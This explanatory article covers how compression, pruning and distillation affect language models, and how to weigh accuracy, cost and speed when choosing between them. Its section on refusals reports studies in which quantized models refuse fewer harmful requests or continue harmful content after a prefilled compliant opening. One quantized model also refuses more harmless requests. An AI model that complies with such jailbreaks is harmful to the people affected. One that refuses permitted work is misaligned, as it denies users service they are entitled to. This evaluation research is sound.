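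A stricter requirement is for the copy to give each possible next token nearly the same probability as the original does. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the copy gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Their overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each token, which is 90%. Helcig and colleagues needed an average of 5 to 6 bits per weight to reach 99% overlap, but for some models benchmark scores stayed within normal variation at as few as 3.3 bits. They chose the number of bits separately for each layer, so simpler methods may need more.

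The overlap is a good guide to how often a model's most likely token changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. In a typical copy, the share of positions at which the most likely token changed was about equal to the missing overlap. At 2 bits, it changed at 94% to 100% of positions.

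At 3 and 4 bits, the damage depends heavily on the model and quantization method. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming and other multi-step problems. The table compares simple rounding with GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use sample text to limit the damage.

| Precision and method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: change in reasoning length | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: change in reasoning length |
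|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| 4 bits, simple rounding | 61.2% | +42.5% | 75.6% | +43.0% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6% | +12.0% | 74.6% | +3.7% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2% | +8.2% | 74.1% | +14.4% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1% | +48.7% | 74.7% | +19.0% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7% | +276.1% | 68.4% | +32.8% |

Each of the six tests had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The 3-bit AWQ copy of the smaller model lost 26.8 points on these tests but only 3.3 on three easier ones, so using only the easier tests would have hidden most of the damage. Longer reasoning can also cancel the speed gained from compression. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B should have produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original, but it took 292 seconds on one test, compared with 285 for the original.

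Further training can repair some of the damage. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that ordinary methods do poorly on Qwen3 models at 2 bits, but that training 3-bit copies on their own reasoning brought the 4B and 8B models within four points of full precision.

### Long inputs and other languages

Mekala and colleagues asked models to find facts hidden in very long texts in 26 languages. BNB-nf4, a common 4-bit compression method, lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 59 points but raised Qwen 2.5 72B's by 0.6 points. The two models are about the same size, so a buyer could not have predicted the difference from the number of parameters or bits.

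On this task, 4-bit methods lost an average of 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. With BNB-nf4, the average loss was 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with few online resources, such as Swahili and Tamil, so the languages with the fewest resources do not always lose most. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), however, translation quality fell most for Zulu and some Indian languages, while French and Japanese stayed close to their original scores. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that small 3-bit models became worse at predicting text in all the languages tested, and that the decline was two to four times larger in languages other than English.

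By contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that quantizing Llama 3.3 70B did not reduce performance more in other languages than in English. The choice of questions can also change the result within one language. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), quantization reduced Qwen 3.5 4B's performance by 1.00% on questions written for Swahili speakers and by 11.65% on questions translated into Swahili.

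### Refusals, confidence and tools

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether compressed models can still write well but become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In nine of 51 combinations of model and format, quality fell by no more than two points or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ copies. In the worst case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8 points in quality but lost 68 in refusals. Formats with 5 or more bits changed refusals by less than 3 points. So did Q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format, though one of its six copies still failed Kadadekar's overall check.

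Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya gave Llama 3.2 3B prompts designed to get around its safety training, and it complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits but 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. In contrast, when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often after quantization, in 24.2% of cases instead of 18.0%. Randomly changing the weights by the same overall amount had almost no effect on average, which suggests that the exact pattern of rounding errors matters.

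Calibration can get worse too. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), compressing a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 4 bits increased the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 18 to 33 points. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person could then pass on too few of them.

A test that allows mistakes can hide the damage compression does to agents. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for a phone company. Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within chance. But calls to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3% of its tool calls. The score hardly changed because the test allows up to ten failed calls per conversation. With a limit of two, the gap between the versions would have been 16.7 points. Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, showed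 no significant harm at 4 bits. Developers can therefore look for risks in the original model's errors before compressing it.

### Pruned and distilled language models

Heavy pruning can stop a reasoning model from finishing its reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines mathematics problems that a small DeepSeek model had solved before pruning. The model failed to finish on 3% of them with 10% of its weights removed, and on 72% with 60% removed. Pruning doesn't always destroy the underlying ability. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that some pruned models could solve as many problems as the originals, or more, when they had several attempts at each.

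A distilled model may learn its teacher's skills without its other behaviors. DeepSeek made one small model by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 800,000 samples from its much larger R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1's safety training used 106,000 prompts, but that no safety training is documented for the smaller model. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) tests whether models reason more on tasks that people find harder. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, while for its students it fell from an average of 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after.

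Some changes are improvements. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On one set of prompts, the distilled models agreed with stereotypes in 8.75% of cases, compared with 1.82% for the chat models, but they leaked private data less often.

### Testing the version that users will get

A developer should test the exact compressed file that users will get and compare its answers with the original's, question by question. This detects small losses better than comparing two totals. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 72% on 1,000 questions. If each model had answered a separate sample of questions, chance could easily explain the gap, which is only about 1.5 standard errors. But if 70 answers became wrong and 40 became right, a fair coin would give a split at least that bad only about 0.3% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly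 worse* (2026) recommends this method, called McNemar's test, and criticizes Dutta and colleagues for not checking whether the changes they found were statistically significant.

The number of flips needs a baseline, because even changes that do no damage cause some. Kaya used an 8-bit copy of each model as the baseline. The 8-bit copy changed the verdict on whether a reply was harmful for 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but did not measurably change the overall rate of harmful replies. A 4-bit copy with a similar number of flips, split about equally between the two directions, would not be a concern.

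The test questions should cover the languages, input lengths and harmful requests the system will encounter, and the developer should record answer length and failed tool calls as well as correctness. The developer also needs to set confidence thresholds again on the compressed copy. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), three models lost 2.8 to 3.7 points of accuracy at 4 bits, but the controlled error rate stayed below the 10% limit because each threshold was set at the precision in use.

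## Choosing between models when the properties conflict

After testing several models for accuracy, speed, cost and other properties, a buyer often finds that none is best at everything. The buyer can combine the measurements into a single score using a weighted sum, or set minimum requirements, discard the models that miss any of them, and pick the remaining model that does best on one chosen measure. The buyer can also discard every model that another one matches or beats on all measures. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier.

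### Three models for one job

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' messages and has three candidates.

| Model | Accuracy | Time within which 95% of requests finish | Price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 900 ms | $4.00 |
| B | 92% | 200 ms | $0.50 |
| C | 91% | 250 ms | $0.60 |

B beats C on every measure, so the company can discard C without deciding how much accuracy or speed is worth. This assumes that it has measured everything that matters. If C were the only model whose reasons staff could follow, and the company cared about that, it could no longer discard C this way. Comparing models on more measures also makes it harder to discard any. If chance decided which of two models did better on each measure, a given model would beat the other on all three measures one time in eight, but with ten measures it would do so only about one time in 1,000.

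The Pareto frontier doesn't determine whether to choose A or B. A requirement that 95% of requests finish within 300 ms does, because it rules out A. CRISP-ML(Q) recommends ruling out models in this way. A fixed cutoff treats 299 ms as acceptable and 301 ms as useless, which may be right for a car's brakes but is too strict for a web page.

Without a time limit, the company can put a price on errors. Per 1,000 requests, A makes 60 errors and B makes 80. If each error costs e dollars, then

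total cost of A = 4.00 + 60e

total cost of B = 0.50 + 80e

A is worth its price only if an error costs more than $3.50 ÷ 20, or 17.5 cents. B is the better choice if a clerk can redirect a misplaced message in two seconds, but A is probably better if that message might be an unread fraud report. This calculation is a weighted sum with weights in dollars. It assumes that every error costs the same and that a low enough price can make up for any number of errors.

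Some models on the frontier never score highest on a weighted sum of accuracy and price, whatever the weights. Suppose model D is 92.5% accurate and costs $3. It is more accurate than B and cheaper than A, so it is on the frontier. D is better value than B only if an error costs more than 50 cents, but A is better value than D whenever an error costs more than about 7 cents. A company with a firm budget of $3 would still choose D if it had to use one model for everything.

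### How the scale can decide the winner

When measures have no common unit, people often rescale each one so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the results. The table shows the resulting scores when accuracy and price are weighted equally, before and after adding a model E that is as accurate as A but costs $40.

| Model | Accuracy score | Price score without E | Average without E | Price score with E | Average with E |
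|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | **0.96** |
| B | 0.33 | 1.00 | **0.67** | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| E | 1.00 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Adding E makes A the winner, although nobody would buy E and neither A nor B has changed. E stretches the price scale so far that the difference between $0.50 and $4 almost disappears. Removing a bad model can also change the result. With only A and B left, each scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, so they tie. A buyer can avoid these changes by fixing the ends of each scale before looking at the candidates, or by using dollars.

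### Rankings that change when cost counts

In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released HELM, an early attempt to test language models on more than accuracy. They tested 30 models on 16 main kinds of task, such as answering questions and summarizing news. For each kind of task, they reported up to seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They did not combine these into one score, so readers had to decide which mattered most.

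Cost is harder to ignore with agents, because a single attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) plotted accuracy against cost for nine models on nine benchmarks. The most expensive run was on the accuracy-cost frontier for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a very cheap model, was on it for seven, though a cheap model can be on the frontier even when its accuracy is low.

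On one set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 solved 30% and o4-mini solved 27%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much, so o4-mini solved far more tasks per dollar. On a web-browsing benchmark, two agents cost $171 and $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. These models are now old, and prices can change after release, as they did when OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper. Rankings also depend on how cost is measured. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and cost for one of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in dollars, but for three when it was measured in tokens.

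An agent's higher position on the frontier may also be due to luck. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalyzed this leaderboard's records on seven benchmarks and compared each agent on a frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the data were not enough to show that the more expensive agent was really more accurate.

Small benchmarks are part of the reason. If two agents differ on m tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is

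2 × (1/2)^m

If one agent wins every task on which two agents differ, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only when there are at least 6 such tasks. On a benchmark of 48 software bugs, the smallest detectable gap is 6 ÷ 48, or 12.5 percentage points, and in practice it is larger because each agent wins some tasks. On a benchmark of 307 programming problems, all four steps along the frontier were significant.

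The most accurate agent cost $170.78 to run on the 48 bugs. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a gap that could still be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The more accurate agent may still be the better choice. It fixed seven more bugs at an extra $19.50 each, which is less than most companies pay a programmer for an hour. If its true advantage were only one bug, fixing that bug would cost an extra $137. To measure the true advantage, a company would have to test both agents on more bugs from its own software.

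Published costs can also be wrong. Most of the costs on the leaderboard were about right, but it listed one run at $489.29, while Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from the run's token records. The original figure apparently counted stored tokens twice. The error made a fairly cheap agent look almost three times as expensive as the most accurate one.

Buyers also have to pay for the comparison. Running all 34 agents on the 48 bugs cost about $5,400. An alternative is to give every agent a small share of the test budget, drop the worse half and repeat. In a simulation using the recorded results, this method met the researchers' target for about $354. At that budget, 80% of the choices were affordable agents that the full data could not distinguish from the best affordable one. The simulation assumed that testers know each task's cost in advance, but they normally don't. Testers who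 save money by skipping the hardest tasks get a misleading estimate of what an agent costs, because agents spent 1.69 times as much on those bugs as on moderately difficult ones.

### Harm that disappears in an average

Some failures are too serious to be offset by a model's strengths in a weighted sum. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In their own tests, some agents booked flights with the wrong card.

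Rabanser and colleagues, who leave safety out of the equally weighted average they use for overall reliability, calculate it separately as

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99. Suppose it scores 0.80 on the other three dimensions. With safety as a fourth part of the average, it would get 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an equally reliable agent that never broke a rule. Over 10,000 tasks, this tiny difference stands for 100 serious incidents.

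The researchers therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for poor safety. Even the separate score can mislead, since an agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks also gets 0.99. An owner needs to know how often serious violations occur, which takes many tests to estimate. If an agent commits none in 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 1%.

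### Improvements with side effects

Improving a model's weak property may make another one worse, as when adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab (2025), in *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems*, collected such side effects from 206 publications. They list 16 design choices, which they call tactics, and 85 "potential quality trade-offs", a count that includes good effects as well as bad. In their summary table, 53 effects are mainly positive, 22 mainly negative and 10 mixed. The negative effects are most often on accuracy and resource efficiency, with six each.

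| Tactic | Mainly improves | Mainly harms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tuning of training settings | Accuracy, reliability, security, portability, fairness | Resource efficiency |
| Automatic choice of algorithm | Accuracy, reliability, maintainability | Resource efficiency, explainability |
| Encrypting data | Security, reliability, data quality | Resource efficiency, accuracy |
| Automatic bias reduction | Fairness, portability | Resource efficiency, accuracy |
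| Shrinking the data set | Resource efficiency | Accuracy, data quality |
| Splitting the system into components | Reliability, maintainability, portability, explainability, accuracy | None found |

The table is useful as a list of things to test after a change. It is not enough to base a decision on, because the researchers did not weigh the size of the effects. For example, the table has a minus sign for encryption and accuracy, but the study behind it found only a slight loss.

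The same team interviewed six people at four Swedish AI companies for *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems* (Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber, 2025). Three of the companies reported a conflict between accuracy and explainability, though one said that clients rarely cared about explanations if the model did its job. Another company uses the method of minimum requirements when accuracy and resources conflict, agreeing on a minimum accuracy with the client. One team spent a lot of effort making a speech-recognition module more accurate when the client mainly needed it to be fast, because the client's requirements had been unclear.

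Vague terms make mistakes in choosing a model more likely. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2024), in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, note that "performance" often means accuracy for a model but speed for code. They advise teams to rank the properties, define each for the part of the system it applies to, discuss the conflicts and only then set measurable targets. In a self-driving system, for example, several models that vote on what the camera shows may be safer than one, but the car has to wait for all of them. The researchers have so far evaluated their method only through interviews with five practitioners.

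### A set of checks for medical models

RISED, a set of tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, applies minimum requirements to medical models before deployment. It is named after its five parts, and the table gives the main check in each.

| Part | Main check | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of decisions that change when the same facts reach the model in a slightly different form | Below 5% |
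| Inclusivity | Difference in AUC between the patient groups with the best and worst results | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change when the alarm threshold moves anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90 | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between predicted risk and a separate measure of medical need | At least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time to process the whole group of test patients | At most 500 ms |

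For reliability, inclusivity and sensitivity, the program calculates a 95% confidence interval for the main check. A model passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the hospital needs more test patients. A model must pass every part except equity, so a fast response can't make up for poor results in one group. Equity doesn't count toward the verdict because the result depends heavily on how people measure need. For one set of artificial patients, the correlation was 0.73 with one measure and 0.60 with another.

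The researchers trained models on six real data sets. Four of them show the pattern.

| Data and predicted outcome | Overall AUC | Reliability | Inclusivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital records, readmission of diabetes patients | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| 2024 US health survey, heart disease | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| 2023 US health survey, diabetes | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
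| 2021–2023 US survey with laboratory tests, diabetes | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |

The differences between groups are a serious concern, and the overall AUC alone would not have shown them. Some are partly due to small samples, since two groups in the 2024 survey had only about 14 and 26 test patients. Without those two groups, the gap was still 0.221.

The sensitivity failures are less convincing. Suppose a model raises an alarm at a risk of 50%. If more than a tenth of patients truly have a risk between 10% and 50%, lowering the threshold to 10% changes more than a tenth of the decisions, so even a model that estimated everyone's risk perfectly would fail. On the artificial patients, the largest change was 19.9% of decisions, but moving the threshold by five percentage points changed at most 2%. A hospital could test only the thresholds it might use,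 and Bellibatlu and colleagues advise users to adjust the default limits.

None of the checks that decide RISED's verdict sets a minimum for overall accuracy. The hospital-records model distinguished patients poorly but had the best reliability result. A model that gave everyone almost the same low risk would rarely change its decisions, even if it was useless. A hospital that uses RISED therefore has to add its own accuracy requirement.

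### Sending easy requests to a cheaper model

A company can also use more than one model. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that choosing between two agents at random can produce any combination of average cost and accuracy on the line between them. If the company in the earlier example sent five in seven messages to A and the rest to B, it would pay an average of $3 per 1,000 messages and get 93.4% right, which is more than D gets right at the same price.

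Routing sends easy requests to the cheap model and hard ones to the expensive model, with the aim of doing better than random choice. In a cascade, the cheap model answers every request first, and a program sends the request to the expensive model if the answer seems doubtful. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues at Stanford University built a cascade called FrugalGPT in 2023 and reported that it could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

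Suppose B makes 80 errors in 1,000 answers, and 50 of them are among its 200 lowest-confidence answers. If A handles those 200 requests instead and gets 35 wrong, the cascade makes 65 errors in total, 30 from B and 35 from A.

| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 requests | Price |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 80 | $0.50 |
| Random choice, 23% to A | 75 | $1.30 |
| Cascade, most doubtful 20% to A | 65 | $1.30 |
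| A alone | 60 | $4.00 |

With the cascade as an alternative, using A for every request is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 54 cents, up from 17.5 cents when B was the only alternative. But the cascade would probably break the 300 ms limit, because a fifth of requests go through B and then A. A router that chooses one model before either runs avoids this double wait, but it has to estimate how hard each request is. If A always took longer than 300 ms, even this router could send it no more than about 5% of requests and stay within the limit.

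A cascade cannot correct wrong answers that look certain, such as B's 30 remaining errors in this example. It can also stop working well when the requests change. If half of them became doubtful, the price would rise to $2.50 and A would get two and a half times as many requests, which could cause long queues. The company would notice this, but it might not notice if B became overconfident on a new kind of request, because the price would stay the same or fall while errors increased. The extra errors might also affect mostly one group, such as customers who write in a language that B handles badly.

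Routing can make a system less consistent too, because a reworded question may go to a different model. An attacker could raise the company's costs by writing messages that look difficult. The company would also have to set the cutoff again after compressing or replacing B. To find errors the cascade misses, it could send a random 1% of all requests to A as well, at an extra cost of about 4 cents per 1,000, and have a person check the cases where A and B disagree.
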